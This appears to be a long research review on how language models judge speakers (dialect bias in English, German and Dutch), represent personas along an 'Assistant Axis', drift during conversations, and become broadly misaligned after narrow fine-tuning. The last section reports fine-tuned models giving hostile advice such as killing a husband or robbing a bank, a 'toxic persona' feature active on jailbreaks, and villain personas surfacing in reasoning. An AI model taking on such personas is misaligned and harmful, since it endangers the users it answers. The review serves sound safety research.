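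The researchers also set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet with no relevance to the crime. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. The researchers counted the outcome with the higher probability as the model's decision, after adjusting for how likely the model found each word without the tweet. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would convict anyone, and the finding is the difference between the dialects.

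### Model size and human feedback

GPT4's two lists in the table do not overlap. Hofmann and colleagues attribute such gaps to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. They compared GPT3, which was not trained this way, with its successor GPT3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the top adjectives for the named group rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For AAE text it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

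One kind of association improved and the other stayed about the same, though the paper describes this as feedback training obscuring racism on the surface. The results also come from a single pair of models, which may differ in other ways. Still, a plausible cause the paper proposes is that common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

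Larger models predicted African American English (AAE) text better and showed less prejudice when a prompt named African Americans, but they showed more prejudice when the text was in AAE. This is evidence that the prejudice against AAE is not merely a result of models being bad at reading it.

### Newer models and other languages

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three models still favoured SAE, but most of the effects were small to moderate when they rated tweets one at a time. The largest effects, averaging 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, were for traits such as being articulate. When the models were given both versions together, the differences grew, by about half on average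 for DeepSeek-V3. Because the models rated the tweets' content, these scores are only indirect evidence of what the models infer about the speaker.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) also found small effects in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, which goes back to measuring probabilities and tests ten open-weight models on prompts about tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after AAE than after SAE. When the researchers replaced the dialect sentences with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the scores were only modestly smaller. The more convincing evidence is that nine or ten of the ten models judged AAE speakers in the same direction as neighbours and roommates.

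Abdullah and Orji also tested Nigerian Pidgin, which made the models more than twice as likely to describe a neighbour as "foreign". However, Pidgin also made "loud" and "quiet" more likely by nearly the same amount, which no coherent stereotype would explain. They suggest that unfamiliar text might make many adjectives more likely at once, and report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a dialect is for the models to predict and how negative its associations are. That correlation is based on averages for only four varieties of English, and a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences.

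In German, the associations are at least as strong. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) paired Wikipedia articles in seven dialects with standard German translations and had ten models assign adjectives to the two writers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the stereotype, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for calling the dialect writer uneducated, although the two texts had the same content. Garbled standard German produced weaker bias on every trait except friendliness. Because the model has to give each adjective to one writer or the other, even a slight lean can settle every choice the same way, so a score of 1.0 does not mean the association is extreme.

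The effect of model size has been only partly replicated. Among models tested in German, larger ones were more biased than smaller ones from the same family in nearly all the comparisons that showed a clear difference. But *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent pattern. Straattaal is a way of speaking Dutch with many words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan heritage languages. Seven models had to assign Straattaal words and their standard equivalents to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. On a similar scale, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for linking Straattaal to the migrant name, while Gemma 3 scored 0.48 with 12 billion parameters and 0.41 with 27 billion.

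In newer studies, naming a dialect often increases bias. Bui and colleagues found more bias when the prompt said that someone writes in a dialect than when it showed the dialect, and Oldenhof and colleagues found that labels strengthened the association. Kondapally and colleagues found that labels increased the bias of two models in side-by-side ratings, but not consistently in separate ones. Both the German and the American teams present this as contradicting the 2024 result, but Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the newer studies mostly named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, but may never have considered speakers of dialects such as Bavarian. Even for race, the 2024 result doesn't always hold. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of human-feedback training, found that every model it tested made unfavourable associations with African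 Americans when the prompt named them.

### How often inferences about authors are right

Unlike these experiments, an early test by Staab and colleagues in 2024 checked models' inferences against the actual authors. According to *SPARC* (2026), they used 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight attributes and showed that models could infer personal information from what people wrote. The profiles are too sensitive to publish, so later researchers often use SynthPAI, a collection of comments that language models wrote while playing invented people.

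*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports predicting the traits of all 300 SynthPAI authors from a model's internal state, without access to their comments. The average error for age was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median. Predictions of sex, relationship status and education were also more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. But if a language model makes a 60-year-old character write like a stereotypical 60-year-old, a classifier that has learned the stereotype will look accurate. SynthPAI's creators validated their own conclusions against real data, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

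In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), three real students whose ages were on record had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Guessing would get a third of the matches right. In a separate test, the models had to estimate the ages without being given options.

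| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's age right without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

An estimate in the last column counts as right if it is within three years of the true age, or if the model gave a range that includes the true age. The weaker models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old, apparently because it is formal and cautious. For five of the six models, stated confidence did not predict accuracy.

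Lee chose these texts because they go against expectation. The 45-year-old, for example, wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. A reader who correctly believes that formal writers are usually older would fail the test, so the errors do not show that the belief is false. With only three texts, neither the errors nor Claude Fable 5's high score can establish how often models misjudge authors in general.

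### Judgments by listeners or facts about speakers

The standard prompt in matched guise probing, "a person who says … tends to be", is the start of an observer's description, so the best prediction is whatever people write about someone who talks that way. A model could represent AAE speakers accurately and still predict an insult, because it has learned how others describe them. Hofmann and colleagues point to parodies of AAE on the web as one likely source.

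Some associations reflect facts about speakers. Earlier research had connected the use of Straattaal with exposure to non-Western social networks, and Oldenhof and colleagues found a strong link between Straattaal and migrant names when they gave 83 Dutch people a reaction-time test. People who used Straattaal made the link about as strongly as those who did not (0.84 and 0.97 on a scale from −2 to 2, with no significant difference). But relative to standard Dutch, non-users rated Straattaal 21 points lower out of 100 than users did. The link with migration looks like common knowledge, but how negatively people rate Straattaal depends on whether they use it.

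Facts and judgments can also reinforce each other. AAE speakers earn less than their SAE-speaking peers, and German dialect speakers earn less than standard German speakers. A model that expects dialect speakers to have less prestigious jobs may have learned a true statistic, but if employers look down on the dialect, their prejudice helped to make it true. Even a true difference between groups leads to over-determination if a model relies on it too heavily.

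Models' judgments of dialect speakers only partly match those of human listeners. In surveys, Germans consider Bavarian and Saxon friendlier than standard German. But when Bui and colleagues asked models for adjectives to describe a dialect writer and a standard German writer, the models called the dialect writer unfriendly in most of the clear results. When the models had to pair the two writers with new co-workers, one chatty and one distant, their choices did fit the stereotype of the friendly dialect speaker.

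For traits such as age or education, researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting many texts whose writers' traits are on record and asking people to guess them. If people's guesses are wrong in consistent ways, a model that makes the same mistakes has probably learned how listeners judge speakers. For a trait like "lazy" there is no record to check, so researchers could instead train two models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without parodies of a dialect's speakers or commentary about them, keeping everything the speakers wrote themselves. If only the first model associated the dialect with "lazy", the association came from what other people had written about its speakers.

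## A map of 275 roles inside three models

The dialect experiments measured what a model expects of one type of speaker at a time. They didn't test how a model arranges many types relative to one another, such as whether it treats a judge as closer to a nurse or to a ghost. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that arrangement by recording three models' activations as the models played 275 roles. The models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, are post-trained and have public weights, so outsiders can run and inspect them. None was a frontier model when the study appeared in January 2026, and none reasoned step by step before answering.

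### From answers to role vectors

The procedure for each role was as follows:

1. The researchers gave the model five persona prompts in turn, such as an instruction to act as a programmer who loves debugging.
2. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which makes 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work, because a harsh character and a diplomatic one should answer differently.
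3. An LLM judge marked each answer as fully in role, partly in role (the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes) or not in role.
4. The researchers dropped the answers that were not in role and averaged the middle-layer activations over every token of the others. They averaged the "fully" and "partly" answers separately, and kept an average only if it covered at least ten answers.

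Each average is a role vector. A role can have two, one for full performances of the role and one for partial ones. This gave 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. The researchers also recorded 1,200 answers from each model with no role, to find the position of the default Assistant.

The activations for a single answer reflect its topic and wording as well as the role. Because the models answered the same questions in every role, comparing two roles' averages should mostly cancel out the effects of topic. But averaging also removes the variation within a role. If a model played five very different nurses under the five prompts, the nurse vector would be the average of the five. Role vectors can therefore show what is typical of how a model plays a role, but not whether its portrayals vary as much as real people in that role do.

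Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, helped to write the list of roles and produced the prompts and questions. The map therefore covers the characters that one model comes up with when asked for variety, including a leviathan, a wraith and an egregore (a group mind from occult lore). Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the list is probably incomplete. Missing roles also affect the next step of the analysis, which looks for the largest differences among the listed roles.

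### The largest differences between roles

That step is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of points differs most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. In an invented example with only two activations per role, the bard is at (−4, −2), the ghost at (−2, −4), the reviewer at (4, 2) and the consultant at (2, 4). All four points lie near a diagonal line, and their positions along it account for 90% of the variance (the average squared distance from the centre). The other 10% comes from their positions across it. A single number per role, its position along the diagonal, therefore captures most of the difference between the roles.

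Real role vectors have thousands of entries, but a few components still cover most of the variance among them. Covering 70% takes 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. The table gives the three roles closest to each end of the first three components.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one end | bohemian, trickster, bard | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | ghost, hermit, wraith |
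| 1, other end | engineer, analyst, researcher | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| 2, one end | chef, bartender, playwright | swarm, hive, egregore | avatar, egregore, swarm |
| 2, other end | synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | procrastinator, amateur, teenager | teenager, amateur, fool |
| 3, one end | archaeologist, collector, composer | caregiver, counselor, empath | idealist, survivor, blogger |
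| 3, other end | teacher, tutor, instructor | hacker, spy, saboteur | robot, mathematician, virus |

The first component runs from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. It is nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' alignments with it correlate above 0.92 between every pair. The second component is also similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), where it separates group minds from ordinary, fallible individuals, but Gemma's separates informal roles from systematic ones. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlate only moderately (0.56), and Gemma's is almost unrelated to either. Lu and colleagues named the components from lists like these and consider every name after the first tentative.

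The default Assistant sits close to one end of the first component, only 0.03 away on a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles. On the other nine of the top ten components, it sits between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The first component therefore seems to measure how much a role resembles the Assistant.

Part of this result may come from how the researchers built the data. Many roles enter the analysis twice, once with the model still calling itself an AI and once without, so the data already contains a contrast between AI and character. A second map, built from 240 character traits instead of roles, did not have this built-in contrast. Its first component ran from traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. This supports the Assistant reading, since developers train models toward the first group of traits and away from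 the second. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that the component separates measured writing from expressive writing.

The 70% figure describes differences between averages of up to 1,200 answers, and these averages are much simpler than the individual answers. Lu and colleagues also took 18,777 Assistant responses from a collection of ordinary chats and found that the persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations. They suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. Some of the explained variance probably also comes from topic or style, because the speaker is always the Assistant and its persona should vary little between chats.

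### The Assistant Axis

For the rest of the study, Lu and colleagues replaced the first component with a direction that they could define directly. They subtracted the average of the $R$ fully in-role vectors from the average activation of the default Assistant:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

The researchers call this direction the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) to the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. They recommend using the axis instead of the first component because the first component may capture something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the default Assistant was not at either end of the first component.

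To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers steered the models along it. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger, because a model usually plays these while still calling itself an AI. They asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba, but when steered away from the Assistant it said it was born in São Paulo.

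All three models gave up their AI identity more often when steered away from the Assistant. Qwen tended to become a human with a birthplace and years of experience, Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama was evenly split between the two. Stronger steering pushed Gemma and Llama into mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role. Llama's planner, for example, changed from Ethan Thompson to Ka'zion and spoke of "the whispers of the cosmos". The list of roles may explain this, because steering away from the Assistant moves the activations towards the average of the other roles, which include many theatrical ones such as bards, prophets and wraiths. With a list of 275 ordinary occupations, the same steering might have produced less theatrical prose.

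### Does the axis exist before post-training?

If models learn about types of speaker in pre-training, base models should already have the axis. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

To test base Gemma, the researchers ran the post-trained model's answers through it rather than having it play the roles itself. They then repeated the analysis on the resulting activations. The first three components closely matched those of the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes this more simply, as extracting the axis from base models and finding that it looked very similar.

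Both models processed the same text, so the match shows that base Gemma represents the same differences between the answers, but not that it would produce those differences when writing as a bard or a reviewer itself. The post-trained model also wrote the answers, so its output determined what counted as a bard's answer. Having base Gemma continue texts by different kinds of human author would be a better test.

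The other test avoids this problem by letting base models write. The researchers took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as these models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. When the models were steered towards the Assistant, more of the speakers in the completions were therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and far fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

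The axis therefore already relates to kinds of people in a model that nobody has trained to be an assistant. This is better evidence than the matching components for Marks and colleagues' view that the Assistant is one of the characters a model learned in pre-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and becomes associated with being an AI later.

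### Drift during conversations

Researchers can also follow a persona through a conversation by measuring how far along the axis each answer's activations lie. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play human users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject, they wrote five users with short backstories, generated 20 topics per user and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models received no persona prompt.

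The models stayed close to the Assistant throughout coding conversations. All three moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature, whichever model played the user. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift. The models mostly stayed near the Assistant in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

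A model's position on the axis depends more on the most recent user message than on the model's previous position. What looks like steady drift may therefore be a response to messages that become steadily more intense. The researchers converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise what a text means, and used them to predict the model's next position. The embeddings explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept models near the Assistant, while disclosures of distress and demands that a model describe its inner experience moved them away. In one conversation, Qwen began far from the Assistant because the user had told it to play a dealer in insider information, but enough ordinary requests for explanations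 brought it back.

Distance from the Assistant correlates moderately with harmful behaviour. The researchers gave each model a role and an unrelated question, measured its position on the axis, then made a harmful request. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers, while the rate for models far from it depended on the role. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character but gives little information about which character it has moved to. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

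To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which despite its name sets a minimum. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of the activations $h$ along it, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose the minimum $\tau$ is 5. An activation at position 8 on the axis stays where it is, and one at position 2 moves up by 3 to 5, whereas ordinary steering would move both. The components at right angles to the axis don't change.

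The researchers set $\tau$ near the Assistant's average position and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. When prompts assigned the models harmful characters, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary). Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers chose the layers and $\tau$ by comparing these same scores, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit.

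They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded to the same messages more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. This is good evidence that the axis helps cause such replies. However, real users would have reacted to the new answers, and the user in each of these conversations was a person or a language model playing a role.

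### Persona vectors for single traits

Chen and colleagues had applied a similar method to individual traits in 2025. For each trait, they obtained a steering direction, called a persona vector, by contrasting a model prompted to show the trait with the same model prompted to suppress it. Beckmann and Butlin report in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that Chen and colleagues found vectors for seven traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The main result was that adding a vector to the activations induced the trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of contrast for their map of 240 traits.

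The vectors are not independent. According to Beckmann and Butlin, several of them shift together when a model is fine-tuned, and the persona directions that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, including one for a toxic persona, are not at right angles to each other. We would expect this if a few broad dimensions underlie many traits. In Lu and colleagues' trait map, 4 components were enough to cover 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and 7 in Llama.

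A persona can also change how a model represents other things. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default Assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, it became strongly active for the phishing task, so the direction tracks the current persona's preferences.

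### Is one direction enough for a persona?

A persona vector reduces a trait to a single direction, and a role vector reduces a role to a single point. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, argue that this leaves out part of a persona. They gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters 350 mathematics problems, with and without an instruction such as to use emojis, write in capitals or adopt Indian culture. They trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether the instruction was present, removed the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the classifier's accuracy was about to fall to chance. The removed directions together form a persona subspace.

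The subspace splits any activations into a persona part and a remainder, which makes it possible to rescale the persona part alone:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{content}} + \beta\, h_{\text{persona}}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ changes nothing, $\beta = 2$ doubles the persona part, and $\beta = 0$ removes it. Ordinary steering adds the same amount however strong the persona already is, while this method makes a larger change when the persona is stronger.

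On 150 further problems, the method could lower Llama's emoji score by 54% or raise it by 71%, compared with 17% and 30% for a single vector made by subtracting averages. But the single vector suppressed capitals and the Chinese persona more strongly in the same model. The two methods differ in how many directions they use and in whether they rescale or add, so the comparison cannot show that the extra directions caused the improvement.

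Another experiment added the directions one at a time. With only the first direction, a classifier detected the emoji instruction perfectly and answers contained 9.5 emojis on average, compared with 13.5 with all the directions. So a single direction captures most of the effect for this persona. Later directions mostly extended the emoji pattern set by the first, and some also removed information about content. An instruction to use emojis is much simpler than a type of speaker, such as a nurse or a conservative, which may well need more directions. We can't tell from the study's six personas, most of which are styles or moods.

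These results are compatible with the small number of components in the map of roles, because Lu and colleagues counted the directions that separate the averages for 275 roles, such as nurse and bard, from one another, while Malik and ElSherief counted those that distinguish text with a persona instruction from text without one. A role could differ from other roles in a few ways and still affect many aspects of an answer.

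### Separate characters or a continuous range

Beckmann and Butlin ask which parts of a language model, if any, might count as a mind. Their answer depends partly on the shape of persona space. They propose that this space contains a few stable regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving. Their candidates are the Assistant, an evil persona and a persona that claims to be conscious. Other roles would be shallower performances on top of these. They cite Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that a model can play Darwin while its representation of what is true hardly changes.

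The map of roles cannot be used to test this, because averages over hundreds of answers would look much the same with or without gaps between regions. The conversation data are some evidence against it. If a model tended to stay in a region, its previous position should strongly affect its next one, but the next position could mostly be predicted from the latest message alone.

An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that a model's earlier turns do have some influence on its persona. A transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them when it produces the next one. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen had come to claim consciousness and shifted the stored results towards the Assistant by about 15%, only for the words that Qwen had produced. They then asked Qwen ten times who it was. Without the edit, it called itself a "ghost in the machine"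 every time, and with the edit it called itself a language model every time, although the visible text was identical in both cases. A persona can therefore persist through the stored results from a model's own earlier turns, at least when the next question is as neutral as "who are you?" Stable regions would require this kind of persistence, but a continuous range of personas could show it too.

### Playing a role and reading a speaker

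Lu and colleagues recorded activations while models were answering in character, whereas the dialect experiments tested what a model infers about a person from their words. A model could use the same directions for both, but it might also play a hermit as a theatrical recluse and still read a real hermit's letters quite accurately. The vectors contain no information about real hermits, so the map cannot show how faithful the portrayals are.

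The base Gemma analysis offers a little evidence that reading a role and playing it involve overlapping representations. Base Gemma only processed the answers, but it arranged them much as the model that wrote them did. However, the answers were written to fit a named role, which makes the speaker far easier to recognise than in ordinary text.

Beckmann and Butlin also measured Qwen's position on the Assistant Axis while it processed the user's messages, again in the conversation about awakening an AI. Applying capping only while Qwen wrote its answers kept those answers near the Assistant but hardly changed the readings on the user's messages. They suggest that the axis describes the user during the user's turns and the model's own persona during the model's turns. However, the experiment used only one conversation, and the readings might reflect the style of the messages. If the axis does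 describe the user, the readings should differ between, say, a consultant and a mystic who ask for the same thing in equally plain words.

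## How training on narrow misbehaviour changes the whole character

Persona drift depends on what a user writes during a conversation, whereas fine-tuning changes how a model begins every conversation. The effects of fine-tuning can reach far beyond the subject of the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots to write insecure code and found that the chatbots also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with human values or interests. According to Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

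### Hostile answers from insecure code

The training set had 6,000 coding requests, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on these answers, which did not warn the user about the flaw. They then asked the models open questions on other subjects. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, GPT-4o suggested that "having him killed could be a fresh start". Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The main test has only eight questions, which leave plenty of room for harmful answers, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

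In a control experiment, the answers also contained insecure code, but the users had asked for it for educational purposes. The model did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code can't be the whole cause of the misalignment in the main experiment. It also matters that the users there hadn't asked for insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect without code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became misaligned, so the effect is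 not simply the loss of a habit of refusing.

The same researchers also trained versions of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number, with no example of how a bad character talks, yet these models also became misaligned. Their written reasoning sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Written reasoning may not reveal what causes an answer, but these references gave the researchers reason to look for personas inside the model.

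### The toxic persona feature

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder they had trained on GPT-4o's activations over some of its pre-training text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity on the test questions increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered with these features, adding a feature to the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models to see whether their answers improved. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

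Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the researchers named the top one the "toxic persona" feature because the pre-training passages that activate it most are usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

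The researchers selected the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so the new finding is what activates them in ordinary text. Most respond to villains, sarcasm or fiction rather than to faulty code or medical errors. One, for example, is active on long satirical passages of bad advice. Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o learned many personas in pre-training, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning amplifies the bad ones because they make the wrong answers more probable. Amplifying a persona also brings out its other behaviour, which then appears on other subjects.

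More than one persona seems to be involved. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and also showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour found in any fine-tuned model.

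The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Their answers became visibly misaligned only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature could therefore give early warning of a problem that a test of a model's answers would miss.

The effect was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. This would make sense if the Assistant persona were still available and fine-tuning had only made it less likely. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such reversals. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this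 effect came from differences in response length. With those differences removed, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

### Villains in a million web documents

If the personas come from pre-training, researchers should be able to find the kind of text the models learned them from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17 to 35% of its answers misaligned, and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the misaligned models, while features for refusal, empathy and the identity of an assistant were less active.

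The researchers chose 25 to 39 features per model whose descriptions looked relevant, and steered with them. The table gives the highest rate of misaligned answers that any one feature caused while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
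| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

The 62% came from a feature that is active when users try to turn an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" one. It closely resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Other features produced different villainous characters. One made Gemma 2 write that all people must worship it, and another made it write rules for how men and women should behave.

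Pushing a model hard in any direction might damage it, so the researchers also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. The highest rate for each random feature averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen features. The descriptions were therefore useful for choosing features, although about 80% of the chosen features had no such effect.

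The researchers then searched one million web documents for the features' sources. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the documents came from an open collection that probably resembles it. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, the researchers ranked all the documents by the feature's average activity. Many of the top documents were about fictional villains, and others were about domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes. Features for sarcasm were active on mocking or ironic writing about almost any subject, much of it in blogs and opinion pieces.

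This shows what the features respond to, but not that these documents created them. Removing such text before pre-training would test that directly, but it was beyond the team's budget, so they fine-tuned models on the documents instead. When they turned the human-written text into answers to suitable questions, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and 32% of the answers were incoherent in the run that reached that rate. When they had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate rose to about 10%, with far less incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents had a weaker effect (4.0% compared with 10.4% for Gemma 3 in the same setting).

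So the villainous content matters, but only in a suitable form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant rather than teaching the model a new one. Harmful advice in the assistant's own style is much stronger evidence that the assistant is a villain than a web page about a villain is. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing made the difference.

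### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues turned this line of thought into a general account in February 2026. In their persona selection model, post-training changes how probable each of the characters from pre-training is as the character of the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example with input $x$ and answer $y$, they ask what sort of character would say $y$ in response to $x$. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In symbols, for a character $c$,

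$$p(c \mid x, y) \propto p(c)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

The rule also applies when the training data isn't malicious. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, because a person who uses such names probably lived in the 19th century. The Alpaca experiments with truthful answers would be a benign example of the same rule.

For insecure code, suppose that the Assistant could be helpful, careless or malicious, with probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1% before fine-tuning. Suppose also that when a user asks for ordinary code, these characters write insecure code 1%, 20% and 50% of the time. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule then gives:

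| Insecure answers seen | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

One insecure answer mostly suggests carelessness, but several in a row suggest malice, because even a careless programmer gets most code right. After thousands of examples, Bayes' rule would put the probability of malice at almost 1, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. Possible reasons are that a malicious character could still behave well on most questions, and that gradient training may not follow Bayes' rule this closely. The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

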